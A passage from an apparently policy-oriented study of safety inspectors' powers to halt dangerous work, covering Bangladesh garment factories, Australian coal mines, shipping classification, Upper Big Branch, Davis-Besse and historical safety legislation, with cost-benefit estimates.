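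Within weeks, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the first signatories included 40 brands and retailers, two global unions and eight Bangladeshi unions. The number of brands had grown to 220 by July 2015. The 2013 text, *Accord on Fire and Building Safety In Bangladesh*, obliged the brands to finance the programme and to make their suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs.

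*The Accord on Safety*, by the Clean Clothes Campaign, which signed the Accord as a witness, describes the inspections. Brands had to disclose which factories supplied them. Engineers from international firms and from Bangladesh then checked each building's structure, wiring and fire safety, and the Accord published their reports with a plan to correct the faults. If repairs closed a factory, the brands and the factory had to compensate the workers, so they had less reason to oppose a closure.

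Each plan set deadlines. A factory that fell behind received warnings, and if it still refused to make repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from it. The engineers could not close a building themselves. If they thought one might collapse, they referred it to a government review panel, which could have it evacuated.

The threat was strong because the brands acted together. Suppose a factory makes a profit of $1 million a year and needs $400,000 of repairs. If one brand that buys 20% of its output leaves, the factory loses about $200,000 a year and may soon find another buyer. If signatories that buy 70% of its output all leave, it loses $700,000 a year and has few other buyers.

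The contract also restrained the brands, which might otherwise have kept buying from a cheap but dangerous supplier. Unions could take a brand to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the decision. Two global unions brought two such cases in 2016, and both were settled. In one, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers' factories. A later version of the contract added an optional, streamlined form of arbitration, according to The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*.

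When the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had corrected about 85% of the faults found in their first inspections, by the Accord's own count, though most were behind schedule. Andalusian olive mills corrected a similar share, 82%, when inspectors could compel them, even though strengthening a building's columns costs far more than most repairs at a small mill. But there was no comparison group, and some factories would have made repairs anyway after such a disaster. The government was also inspecting factories, and North American retailers had started a rival programme.

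The best causal evidence comes from an experiment by the economist Laura Boudreau with brands in that rival programme. Bangladeshi law required factories to run worker-manager safety committees, and she randomly chose which of 84 factories the brands would press to comply. Compliance rose and measures of workers' safety improved slightly, with no detectable loss of efficiency. This supports the view that buyers can enforce a safety law when the state does not. The experiment did not test structural repairs or their effect on building collapses.

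The brands had meant to leave eventually. The agreement that followed in 2018, reproduced in Ethique sur l'étiquette's *2018 accord full text* (2018), was due to expire in May 2021, with a national regulator taking over the inspections. Instead, a new private body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took them over in 2020. The brands still have binding duties under the Bangladesh Safety Program, an addendum to the 2023 International Accord.

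Factory owners sit on the new council's board with brands and unions. This partly addresses their complaint that they had to obey an agreement they had never signed and often pay for the repairs it required. But it also gives them a share of control over the inspectors who check their factories, which they did not have under the original Accord.

### Union inspectors in New South Wales

Coal miners in New South Wales, Australia, have appointed their own inspectors since 1876. For decades these inspectors had little power. One warned of dangerous coal dust at the Bellbird colliery before an explosion killed 21 miners there in 1923, much as inspectors later did at Centralia. *Guardians of Mine Safety* (Quinlan, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history. The Mining and Energy Union commissioned and paid for the study, and wants the state to restore similar inspectors in metal mines,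 which lost theirs in 2004.

The modern inspectors, called industry safety and health representatives, are experienced miners with a supervisor's qualification. The union nominates and pays them, and a minister appoints them. The programme has four inspectors and cost the union about A$1.4 million in 2025, including travel and training.

The NSW *Work Health and Safety (Mines and Petroleum Sites) Act 2013* lets these inspectors suspend operations at a coal mine if they believe that the mine has broken safety law or departed from its own safety management system, and that this failure endangers workers. The danger need not be imminent, but the inspector must identify a failure to comply, which is not required for an American imminent danger order or a British prohibition notice.

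The union inspector must tell the operator which operations to suspend, why, and what could remove the danger. The operator must obey immediately or commit an offence, though work to remove the danger can continue. The inspector must also try to notify the state regulator before giving the order, or as soon as practicable afterwards if the risk is serious and imminent. The order lapses when a government inspector arrives and assesses the problem, and from then on only a public official can keep work stopped against the operator's wishes.

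Union inspectors seem to use this power rarely. In interviews for a 2018 study that Quinlan and colleagues draw on, they said that consultation resolved 99% of issues. The figure is self-reported and does not show how many mines they stopped. Still, the threat alone can be effective, as Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected. One miner who had served as a site safety representative recalled sending managers a "last warning" that the next step would be a formal notice or a call to the union inspector, and said that managers sometimes gave in then.

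Being employed by the union also protects these inspectors from the mine's managers. The inspectors can delegate the power to suspend work to a trained representative employed at the mine, but they seldom do, because that person could face reprisals. One such representative told researchers that issuing notices "puts us under the spotlight".

Senior government inspectors interviewed for the 2018 study said that they generally upheld the suspensions and that the union inspectors were good at separating safety from industrial disputes. Mine managers' views are harder to find. The 48 people interviewed for *Guardians of Mine Safety* were miners, safety representatives and union officials, and the unions had identified them for the researchers.

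In its 2021–22 annual report, the state's Mine Safety Advisory Council, which includes employers, unions and the regulator, recorded that it did not agree to extend the scheme to metal mines, "noting three members did not support this decision". The wording more naturally means that three members disagreed with the refusal, though Quinlan and colleagues take the three to be opponents of extension and point out that they were far from a majority. Unions held three seats on the council in 2024, so the three may well have been the union members, outvoted by the rest.

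### Evidence from Queensland

Union members in Queensland elect similar inspectors for four-year terms, and these inspectors' records are more detailed. In *Safeguarding Workers*, Walters, Johnstone and colleagues (2016) analysed 1,165 inspection reports from 19 coal mines. Union inspectors wrote 47% of the reports, government inspectors wrote 52%, and representatives at the mines wrote a few. Quinlan and colleagues report that 94% of the site inspections covered at least one hazard that could kill, such as fire, falling rock or flooding. Union inspectors were more likely than government inspectors to mention these three hazards, and less likely to mention electrocution.

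That focus is valuable in an industry prone to disasters, but a report that mentions a hazard does not prove that anyone fixed it. The union also funded this study and supplied the reports.

The same records contain some evidence on whether the union inspectors stopped work too readily. Operators seldom appealed. When they did, the state inspectorate mostly upheld the suspension or replaced it with an order to make repairs while work continued. Quinlan and colleagues treat both outcomes as signs that the union inspectors had acted responsibly. A replacement order confirms that something needed fixing, but it also implies that work did not have to stop. The union inspectors told researchers that they would have issued the milder order if the law had let them. Some of Queensland's stoppages may therefore have happened because the inspectors lacked this power, which the state could grant.

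None of this shows that union inspectors reduce deaths or injuries. Quinlan and colleagues compare coal mines in New South Wales with metal mines, where serious injury rates have trended worse and miners are more afraid to report hazards. But Queensland kept worker inspectors in both, and its metal mines still had higher fatality rates than its coal mines between 1999 and 2020, so something other than worker inspectors could explain the gap in New South Wales.

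Each inspector would need to prevent only three serious injury or disease claims a year to justify their cost. One inspector costs about A$350,000 a year, and Quinlan and colleagues put the cost of each such claim at more than A$120,000.

### Safety powers in labour disputes

An inspector employed by a union might use a stop order to gain an advantage in a dispute over pay or jobs. The Queensland Resources Council, which represents mining companies, claimed that the state's three union inspectors had abused their power to close mines. OHS Career's *CFMEU threatens to close Queensland mines on safety proposal* reports that the council wanted the union inspectors to apply to a government inspector, who would decide whether to close a mine. The union threatened to close mines if the government agreed to this proposal. The threat did not use the inspectors' safety powers, but it was unlikely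 to reassure people who doubted that the union could keep safety separate from industrial disputes.

In another dispute, the union inspectors issued directives about coal dust to every underground coal mine in Queensland three days before Christmas. The Resources Council called this a "coordinated tactic", according to Mining Monthly's *QRC defends Queensland coal dust management standards*, though its chief executive said mines obeying the law were unlikely to be affected. Directives to every mine at once look more like a campaign than a judgment about conditions at any one mine. But the hazard was real, because black lung, a disease caused by coal dust, had returned after the industry thought it was almost eradicated.

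Defenders of the union inspectors point out that Queensland law lets the inspectors act only for safety purposes and forbids them to impede production unnecessarily. New South Wales has a stronger safeguard, because a government inspector's visit ends the suspension. A bad order can still be expensive before that visit. A six-hour wait would cost $100,000 at the mine in the earlier ventilation example, which lost $400,000 for each day halted. The government could reduce that cost by sending its inspectors faster. Requiring union inspectors to get permission first would leave miners exposed to the danger during the wait.

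According to International Coal News, the inquiry into New Zealand's 2010 Pike River mine disaster, which killed 29 men, recommended letting worker and union representatives stop operations when there was immediate danger, but requiring them to take other concerns to a government inspector. This compromise seems sensible if the government inspector responds quickly, because representatives could act at once when delay could be fatal, and employers would get a second opinion where they have the best case for one.

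Another objection is that these inspectors answer to only some of the people they protect. In New South Wales, a single union nominates them. The union has about 14,000 members in the state, and about 25,500 people work in coal mining there, so at least 45% of those workers have no say in who is nominated. The minister can refuse an unsuitable nominee and suspend or revoke an appointment. An inspector who loses the post this way can seek an external review. A Queensland board of inquiry into a 2020 mine explosion nevertheless concluded that union appointment was the best available method because it made the inspectors independent of managers and the government.

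### Ships that need a private certificate

Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, write technical rules for ships and inspect them. The shipowner chooses the society and pays it, so the societies have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors did under the old rules. But if an owner misses an inspection or ignores required repairs, the society can withdraw the ship's "class", the status that certifies it meets the rules. Without class, the owner will struggle to find insurance or cargo for the ship. International rules require a ship's structure and machinery to meet a recognised society's standards, and insurers usually insist on this too. Many governments also let the societies carry out official inspections for them.

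A shipowner may look for a more lenient classification society. The leading societies have tried to prevent this by agreeing not to accept one another's ships until the owners complete overdue repairs. But a society that often withdraws class still risks losing customers to societies outside the agreement.

Port officials are public employees and provide a check that the owner does not control. They can detain a visiting ship that is unsafe to sail until the owner repairs it. European and North Atlantic ports share their results under the Paris Memorandum and publish how often each society was responsible for the faults behind a detention. A lenient society therefore risks exposure, as Gujarat's auditors did under the re-checks. Anyone who licenses private verifiers of AI systems would need a similar check.

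Comparing detained ships with others is a poor way to find out whether detention prevents accidents, because officials detain the ships in the worst condition. Suppose these ships have a 3% yearly chance of a serious accident before detention and 2% after repairs, while other ships have a 1% chance. Detention would have cut their risk by a third, but they would still have serious accidents at twice the rate of other ships.

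In a 2011 study of about half a million ship arrivals, Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij estimated how inspections changed a ship's chance of total loss. They valued the average benefit of an inspection by port officials at roughly $70,000 to $190,000, far more than it cost. The estimate covers inspections in general, most of which do not end in detention, so it does not isolate the effect of the power to hold a ship in port. It suggests that public inspectors prevent losses even among ships that private classification societies have already approved.

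A classification society's failures can be disastrous, and its liability for a bad certificate can depend on where the victims sue. The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted hundreds of kilometres of coast. French courts convicted its classification society, RINA, of negligence in renewing the ship's certificate. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the Spanish government sued another society, the American Bureau of Shipping, in the United States and lost.

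Shipowners have better protection against a mistaken stop order than most operators do. Under international rules, a port state that unduly detains a ship owes the owner compensation. An American mine operator who successfully appeals a withdrawal order normally gets nothing for the lost production. Compensation is fairer to the owner, but it gives port officials another reason to hesitate when they suspect a ship is dangerous but are not yet sure.

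## Inspectors who could have stopped work and did not

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal inspectors had every power in the Mine Act and used some often. In 2009 they issued 517 citations and orders at the mine, up from 197 the year before, according to the agency's review of its own conduct (MSHA 2012). More than 50 were withdrawal orders, but only one was for imminent danger, and none got the mine operator to remove the coal dust that later exploded.

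Some of the orders were too narrow. In one case, the company had failed to check the ventilation of a worked-out area at two required points. The inspector noted that methane could build up and ignite, but closed only the two points. Agency policy called for withdrawing everyone an explosion could reach.

The disaster began when friction from a coal-cutting machine ignited methane. The burning gas set off a larger pocket of methane, and that explosion ignited coal dust through the northern part of the mine. MSHA's reviewers found no evidence that the agency's failings had caused any of this. In *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012), the four outside experts on the Independent Assessment Panel wrote that this finding understated what better enforcement could have done. They accepted that no inspector could have prevented the first spark.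 But inspectors had passed four times through a tunnel that lacked required roof supports, and a roof fall there later choked off the air that should have diluted the methane. Inspectors had also failed to act on the coal dust. The panel concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it.

### Stricter powers left unused

Eight violations in the year before the explosion met MSHA's criteria for review as "flagrant", the category with the highest fines. The district office reviewed none of them. The agency proposed ordinary fines totaling a little over $240,000, when the maximum would have been $1.76 million.

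MSHA can also investigate individual managers for knowingly breaking the rules. Inspectors and their supervisors recommended this six times at Upper Big Branch, but the district opened only one preliminary inquiry, which led to no further action. One of the rejected cases concerned loose coal up to 24 inches deep in a section where an inspector had measured 2.9% methane. The senior investigator wrote that the condition had lasted only about eight hours and did not pose a high degree of risk.

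The heaviest sanction was a pattern-of-violations notice, after which each new serious violation brings a withdrawal order. In 2007 a screening showed that the mine's rate of serious violations was nearly twice the national average. MSHA warned the company and gave it three months to cut the rate by 30%. The company cut it by 51% and avoided the notice, but violations rose sharply in 2009. A second screening that year should have flagged the mine again, but a programming error left out eight citations. MSHA discovered the error a week after the explosion.

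The error may have mattered less than it seems. If MSHA had followed the timetable it used in 2007, the company's trial period would have ended around the end of March 2010, days before the explosion. A warning might have prompted another clean-up, but withdrawal orders under a pattern notice would probably have come too late.

The process rarely led to a notice at any mine. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) found that MSHA took 13 years to write the rules for this power and included limits that were not in the law. The first two notices to take full effect came in April 2011, a year after the disaster.

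Operators could also delay the process by contesting violations, because the screening counted only those that were final. MSHA's proposed coal penalties more than tripled between 2006 and 2010, and operators contested far more of them. Congress had meant the higher fines as a deterrent, but they helped to delay a stronger deterrent. In Upper Big Branch's district, the number of undecided contested violations rose from 339 in January 2006 to 19,618 in April 2010, while the agency kept the same three staff to handle them. On the day of the explosion, the mine's owner was still contesting 366 violations and nearly $1.2 million in penalties.

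### What the company hid

The company made inspection harder. Guards announced when inspectors arrived, and foremen underground then spread rock dust, redirected air or shut down a section before the inspector reached it. Managers recorded hazards in production reports instead of the official examination books, and intimidated miners who might have complained. The company also failed to report injuries. MSHA's corrected rate of injuries causing lost or restricted workdays at the mine in 2008 was 89% higher than the rate the company had reported.

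Federal law forbids advance warning of inspections. Five inspectors suspected that staff were warning miners underground, but none issued a citation for it. MSHA's policy barred its own employees from giving warnings but included no guidance on what counted as a violation by an operator.

Concealment doesn't explain everything, because the company could not hide missing roof supports or dust throughout the mine. Even its official books contained useful evidence. On the day an inspector cited one conveyor belt for accumulated coal, the books showed that the belt had needed cleaning for 11 consecutive shifts. The inspector had documented reviewing the books, but estimated how long the coal had been there from the size of the pile and rated the company's negligence as moderate.

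### Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, regulators considered one large shutdown rather than many small ones. In early 2001 another American plant found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through a reactor's lid. That August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their lids by the end of the year or explain why they could wait. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep the reactor running until it was refuelled the following spring.

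NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor by 31 December 2001, but then accepted a compromise that let FirstEnergy run it until 16 February 2002 with precautions, such as a slightly lower operating temperature. In March, workers repairing a tube found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick, which was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, still contained the cooling water.

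The regulators had known about the risk of cracks but not about the hole. Clues at the plant had included rust-coloured deposits on the lid and air filters that kept clogging with rust. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The inquiry also found that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger, although the law let it act when it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chair rejected the criticism and defended the decision as a judgment about safety.

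### Whether stopping would have been worth the cost

The threshold described earlier, the cost of a halt divided by the cost of the accident, gives a rough test of both decisions. Upper Big Branch produced an average of about 3,400 tons of coal a day in 2009. If the coal was worth $100 a ton, a week's closure to clean up the dust and install roof supports would have cost about $2.4 million. The mine's new owner later agreed to a $209 million settlement with the Justice Department. The settlement is a crude estimate of the disaster's cost, and probably too low for 29 deaths, but it gives a threshold of about 1.1%.

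The panel noted that friction ignites methane about 14 times a year on American longwalls, the type of coal face where the explosion began. The country had 39 active longwall mines, so each had about a 9% chance of an ignition in any three months. A week's closure for clean-up would have been worthwhile if it kept the mine safe for three months and at least one ignition in eight would otherwise have become a disaster. Most ignitions in a well-kept mine do not become disasters, but this mine had poor ventilation and dust throughout, so that threshold seems easy to meet and closure was very probably justified.

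Davis-Besse is a closer case. Suppose that replacement electricity cost $1 million a day and a Fukushima-scale disaster would cost $200 billion. Closing the plant 47 days earlier would then have been worthwhile if it removed at least a one in 4,300 chance of such a disaster. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a six in 1,000 chance of core damage over the year before the shutdown, or about one in 1,300 for the 47 days if the risk was spread evenly. Closing earlier would therefore have been worthwhile only if at least three in ten core-damage accidents would have been as bad as Fukushima. When the core at Three Mile Island partly melted, the containment building held.

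However, the plant had to close for refuelling and inspection within weeks anyway. If doing that work early cost only $10 million, the required share falls from three in ten to about one in 15. The regulators should probably have issued the order, even though they could not have known how much damage the inspection would reveal.

### Why the powers went unused

Missing information hindered inspectors at both sites, though the regulator had some of it. After methane burst from the floor at Upper Big Branch in 2004, MSHA's technical experts described ways to reduce the danger. They addressed their second memorandum to an acting district manager who had left five days earlier. His successor never saw it, and the mine's ventilation plan never included the precautions. The district had six managers between June 2003 and October 2006.

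A vacancy at the local field office also weakened supervision before the explosion. One of the office's two supervisors went on leave in May 2009 and then retired. The temporary replacements who oversaw inspections of the mine that autumn missed many of the gaps in their inspectors' work. MSHA's reviewers found that vacancies at headquarters, which had worried Congress, made no difference.

A high burden of proof mattered most at Davis-Besse. At Upper Big Branch it affected the special penalties more than ordinary withdrawal orders. In three cases in the same district, the district manager wanted a flagrant penalty and the Labor Department's lawyers disagreed. But the district failed to review the eight violations because of unclear instructions and poor tracking, so a lower legal standard would not have fixed that failure.

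Pressure to protect production is well documented only at Davis-Besse. MSHA's inspectors interrupted work dozens of times in a year, which does not suggest that the agency was afraid of the company. Fear of being wrong is harder to assess. The panel complained that MSHA's interviewers asked inspectors whether they knew the rules but seldom why they had not applied them, so the review could easily have missed psychological or institutional reasons.

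Understaffing and inexperience explain more at Upper Big Branch. The senior investigator said a staff shortage had kept his group from pursuing some cases that seemed to have merit, and managers sometimes sent investigators to help with routine inspections. MSHA had hired all but one of the mine's lead inspectors since 2006, and the newest had 13 months' experience. WFAE (2012) reported that Davitt McAteer, a former MSHA head who led a separate investigation, blamed an understaffed district office and weak leadership.

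The panel doubted that hiring more inspectors would be enough. Experienced candidates were scarce, and an inspector might have to check several hundred items in one visit. MSHA's coal staff had more than 4,500 pages of instructions, some contradictory or out of date. Reviews after five earlier mine accidents had all found incomplete inspections and poor supervision. The panel suggested concentrating inspections on riskier mines and making operators monitor their own dust and ventilation. That would save inspectors' time but require trusting data from operators such as the one at Upper Big Branch, which falsified its records.

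### Mines that nobody inspected

MSHA's *Corrective Action Plan* reports that by the end of 2013 the agency had addressed every recommendation from its internal review. The backlog of disputes has also shrunk, from a peak of about 89,000 violations in December 2010 to an estimated 7,000 at the end of fiscal year 2025. The estimate assumes that the 1,151 cases then at trial level at FMSHRC contained about as many violations each as the cases settled in Upper Big Branch's district.

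But inspectors cannot stop work at a mine they do not visit. AIHA (2026) notes that the Labor Department's inspector general criticised MSHA in a January 2026 report for dropping required inspections at 176 mines that inspectors had initially been unable to enter. Those mines went two to four years without an inspection. The finding almost certainly comes from an earlier audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023), which covered fiscal years 2018 to 2021 and described lapses of the same length.

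That audit estimated that MSHA failed to complete 1,589 required inspections at 1,154 mines over the four years, while reporting a completion rate of nearly 100%. The missed inspections were equivalent to only about 2% of those it recorded. In about four-fifths of the cases, an inspector had apparently found the mine idle and MSHA had cancelled the requirement. MSHA argued that an attempted inspection could replace a real one. This is a fair defence of the inspectors who made the trip, but they still had not examined the hazards at those mines.

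The pandemic made matters worse by taking away almost 27,000 days of inspectors' time, by MSHA's estimate. But staff shortages were not the only cause, since the inspector general had found similar faults in 2011. An earlier audit, by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2007), blamed missed coal mine inspections on both limited resources and managers who put too little emphasis on inspections.

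Mislabeled mines were part of the problem in the Pacific. Hantz (2024) warned in *Urgent Concerns for Miner Safety and Health* that MSHA had never carried out mandatory inspections in at least three US territories. Government Executive (2025) reported that the agency had wrongly classed 51 active mines there as "new", a status that requires no inspections. In December 2023 a manager told an employee to relabel them as abandoned. The employee refused, and another official made the change.

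The number of inspectors has also fallen for other American workplaces. OSHA went from 846 inspectors in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, a fall of 13%, according to inspector general figures reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA faces significant challenges*. Even with its state partners, OSHA expected to have only one inspector for every 84,000 workers in 2026.

### Stopping when work was safe enough

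MSHA issued a pattern notice to one mine in 2008, but the review commission cancelled it after the operator successfully challenged enough of the underlying violations. An agency that loses its first attempt to use a power has reason to hesitate before using it again.

A Japanese case shows how expensive an unjustified halt can be, although judges rather than inspectors ordered it. In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court barred Shikoku Electric from running its Ikata 3 reactor because an enormous eruption of Mount Aso, about 130 kilometres away, might reach the plant. The court lifted the ban in September 2018 after finding too little evidence that such an eruption was likely. The company had estimated the extra cost at about 3.5 billion yen (some $30 million) a month. The reactor restarted about nine months late, so the total was probably around $270 million.

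Assuming again that a disaster would cost $200 billion, that halt was worthwhile only if the chance of a catastrophic eruption in those nine months was above about one in 700. Aso last erupted on that scale about 90,000 years ago, which suggests the chance was closer to one in 120,000. The halt was also unlikely to settle the question, since nine months would reveal almost nothing about the volcano. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, workers could find out whether the reactor was safe just by shutting it down and examining the lid.

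## Laws passed after accidents

The inspectors at Upper Big Branch got many of their powers from laws passed after earlier explosions. Most American mining laws up to 1977 followed disasters, as did the main safety laws for steamboats, British railways and offshore oil. Experts had usually proposed the remedies years earlier.

### Steamboat boilers

In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council recommended testing steamboat boilers and fitting each with two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering. The city passed this advice to the state legislature, which ignored it, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, reported to Congress on federally funded boiler experiments and proposed compulsory inspection, minimum standards and penalties. The Senate passed a bill in January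 1838, but the House acted only after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati that April. Estimates of the death toll range from 120 to more than 180.

The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838) left inspectors dependent on owners. An owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector $5 to examine the boilers. The inspector gave an opinion on whether they were sound, but the law prescribed no test. Inspectors could have blocked a boat's licence by refusing a certificate, but the law did not punish them for issuing a false one. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce reported that some inspectors had certified boats without going aboard, taking the master's word that all was well.

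Opponents of regulation argued that owners and crews would be careful anyway, because owners risked their money and crews risked their lives. The committee replied that insurance covered part of an owner's loss, that managers might pursue dividends, and that engineers grew used to danger. It recommended rigid inspection and a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector pumps water into a boiler at high pressure to expose hidden weaknesses. A bill in the U.S. Congress in the mid-1840s, which did not become law, also included the test and would eventually have let steamboat engineers elect the inspector.

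Congress finally required the test in August 1852. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, attributes more than 700 deaths to seven boiler explosions in the previous eight months. That figure probably includes other accidents. Data in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) imply about 240 deaths from explosions in all of 1852 on the western rivers, where most explosions happened.

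The law that U.S. Congress passed in 1852 gave inspectors much more power over passenger steamers:

- Every year they had to test each boiler, normally at one and a half times its working pressure for the high-pressure type.
- If they refused a certificate, the owner could not take the boat to another board of inspectors until the faults were gone. Carrying passengers without a certificate brought the same penalties as having no licence.
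- They could order repairs between yearly inspections. An owner who ignored the order and kept sailing became liable for any harm to passengers, but the inspectors could not hold the boat in port.
- They licensed engineers and pilots, and could revoke a licence for negligence.

The government now paid the inspectors, which removed their most obvious conflict of interest, but they still depended on politicians. Soon after the law took effect, an engineer complained in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that the new administration had replaced able supervising inspectors with people who knew nothing about steam. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* accused officials in another district of being too lenient with owners.

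Explosions per mile travelled on the western rivers more than halved between 1833–37 and 1839–43. The rate was already falling before the 1838 law, however, and Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the law once they allowed for that trend. They attribute the decline to better machinery and management. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is The Latest In A Series Of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) counts at least 70 explosions and more than 600 deaths between 1841 and 1848, but these totals alone don't show whether the law worked, because river traffic was growing fast.

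The 1852 law made a detectable difference. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per mile travelled averaged 63% below the rate predicted from earlier trends. The gap narrowed from 77% in the first year to 42% in the last, so the law may partly have hastened improvements that owners would eventually have made anyway. Safer water pumps had also spread just before the law passed. The study cannot separate the effects of the inspectors' new powers, the change in who paid them and the compulsory test, though it suggests that the test mattered most.

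The same data imply that explosions killed about 1,440 people on the western rivers between 1841 and 1852. If Congress had passed the stronger law when the Senate committee asked for action in 1840, and deaths had fallen by the same 63%, about 900 of those people would have survived.

### British railways

Parliament created a railway inspectorate in 1840. From 1842 its parent department, the Board of Trade, could postpone the opening of a new passenger line that an inspector considered dangerous. Once a line was open, inspectors could investigate accidents and recommend changes, but they could not compel a company to make them.

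Britain's railway inspectors repeatedly recommended three safety measures. The block system allows only one train at a time into each section of track, whereas many companies had let a second train follow after a few minutes. Interlocking prevents a signalman from setting signals and points that conflict. Continuous automatic brakes work on every carriage and come on by themselves if the train breaks apart. Inspectors had urged companies to adopt the block system for decades, and the Board of Trade told them in 1877 that brakes should be automatic.

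Officials hesitated to make the block system and interlocking compulsory, partly because they feared that a railway company using government-approved equipment would blame the government for its next accident. Parliament instead made companies publish their progress in installing them. By 1889 most busy main lines had both systems, so advice and publicity had achieved a good deal, but a company that did not mind the criticism could still refuse to install them.

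On 12 June 1889 an excursion train carrying many Sunday-school children stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew divided it, intending to take the front part on first. The brakes were not automatic, so uncoupling the rear carriages released their brakes, and they ran back down the hill into a following train. About 80 people died. Automatic brakes would probably have held the carriages, and the block system would have kept the second train off that section of track.

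Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act 1889 within three months of the Armagh rail disaster. The Act let the Board of Trade order companies to install block signalling, interlocked points and signals, and continuous automatic brakes on passenger lines. In 1901 no passenger died in a train accident in Britain, though the law deserves only part of the credit because many companies had already adopted the equipment.

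### Piper Alpha

Before the Piper Alpha disaster, officials ignored advice to change who carried out offshore safety inspections. In 1980 a government committee on offshore safety recommended leaving responsibility for it with the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production. Two trade union members dissented and wanted the Health and Safety Executive to take over.

On 6 July 1988, a gas explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. A Department of Energy inspector had visited the platform in June. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. His 1990 report made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Responsibility for offshore safety moved to the Health and Safety Executive in April 1991, 11 years after the two dissenters had proposed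 it.

Operators also had to write a "safety case", a document that identifies the major hazards on a platform and explains how the operator controls them. They could not run a platform until the regulator accepted its safety case. This requirement is unusually broad for a rule that followed a single accident, because it covers hazards unrelated to Piper Alpha.

### The MINER Act and the bills that failed

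The Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response (MINER) Act of 2006 was narrower. In January that year, an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia trapped 13 miners. Rescuers took about 41 hours to reach them, and by then all but one had died, most from carbon monoxide. Congress passed the act in June, after an accident at another mine killed five. It required more emergency oxygen, better communication and tracking underground, faster rescue teams and stronger seals around abandoned areas.

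The 1969 mining law let the government require refuge chambers, sealed spaces with their own air where trapped miners can wait. Regulators did not generally require them until the end of 2008, after the MINER Act had ordered research on them.

Most of these measures help miners survive an explosion, but none of the 29 who died at Upper Big Branch in 2010 had reached a refuge chamber. Preventing that explosion would have required better ventilation and less coal dust, both of which older rules already covered. Gowrisankaran and colleagues note that there was no measurable change in severe accidents after the 2006 law.

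The law's higher fines may have done more. Li (2022), in *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity*, studied mines that inspectors had cited for "flagrant" violations, a category the law created. Injuries fell by 20% afterwards and output per miner by 6%. Li valued the lost output at 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. Mines are probably cited at a low point, so some of the drop in injuries might have happened anyway.

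After Upper Big Branch, Democrats in Congress proposed a much broader law. It would have let MSHA subpoena documents and witnesses, made it easier to act against mines with a pattern of violations, increased criminal penalties and protected miners who reported hazards. Opponents wanted to wait for the investigations to finish. They could also point out that inspectors already had strong powers and had not used them well.

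On 8 December 2010, eight months after the explosion, the House voted 214 to 193 for the bill, but it failed because its sponsors had used a fast procedure that needed a two-thirds majority. Republicans had won control of the next House a month earlier, and later versions of the bill made no headway. Public pressure was no longer strong enough to overcome the opposition.

Some changes happened without that bill. A financial reform law passed in July 2010 made listed mining companies disclose their safety violations to investors. MSHA also tightened its rules on coal dust, and in 2013 it stopped requiring violations to be final before they counted towards a pattern. An agency can sometimes fix a weak power even when Congress will not, if the weakness is in the agency's own rules.

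### How mines respond to a disaster nearby

Operators may become more careful after a disaster even if the law stays the same. Gowrisankaran and colleagues tested this with quarterly records from American underground coal mines between 2000 and 2014. Five accidents in those years killed at least five people each. The researchers excluded the five accident mines and studied other mines in the same states. They compared each mine with its own usual performance and adjusted for changes at mines nationwide.

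In the second year after a disaster, output per hour worked fell by 11%. Accidents that caused neither death nor permanent disability fell by 18%, and deaths fell by 80%. The figure for deaths is less reliable because deaths are rare and the death rate was also unusually low in some quarters before the disasters.

The results changed as the researchers revised the paper. The original version, *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015), also covered surface mines and found only limited evidence that productivity fell.

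| Version | Less severe accidents | Deaths | Output per hour | Cost of lost output compared with safety gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, April 2015 | −23% | −68% | −7%, marginally significant | No single ratio |
| Revision of about 2017 | −17% | −83% | −11% | 2.7 times |
| Revision of January 2018 | −18% | −80% | −11% | 2.51 times |

To calculate the latest ratio of costs to safety gains, the researchers valued each death avoided at $6.5 million and each less severe accident avoided at $30,000, which made the safety gains worth $1.93 per hour worked. A mine whose workers produce 11% less needs about 12% more hours to dig the same coal. With labour at $40 an hour, this costs $4.84 per hour, giving a ratio of 2.51. The paper gives the fall in deaths as 0.24 per million hours in one place and 0.26 in another. The ratio uses the larger number, and the smaller one would bring it back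 to about 2.7.

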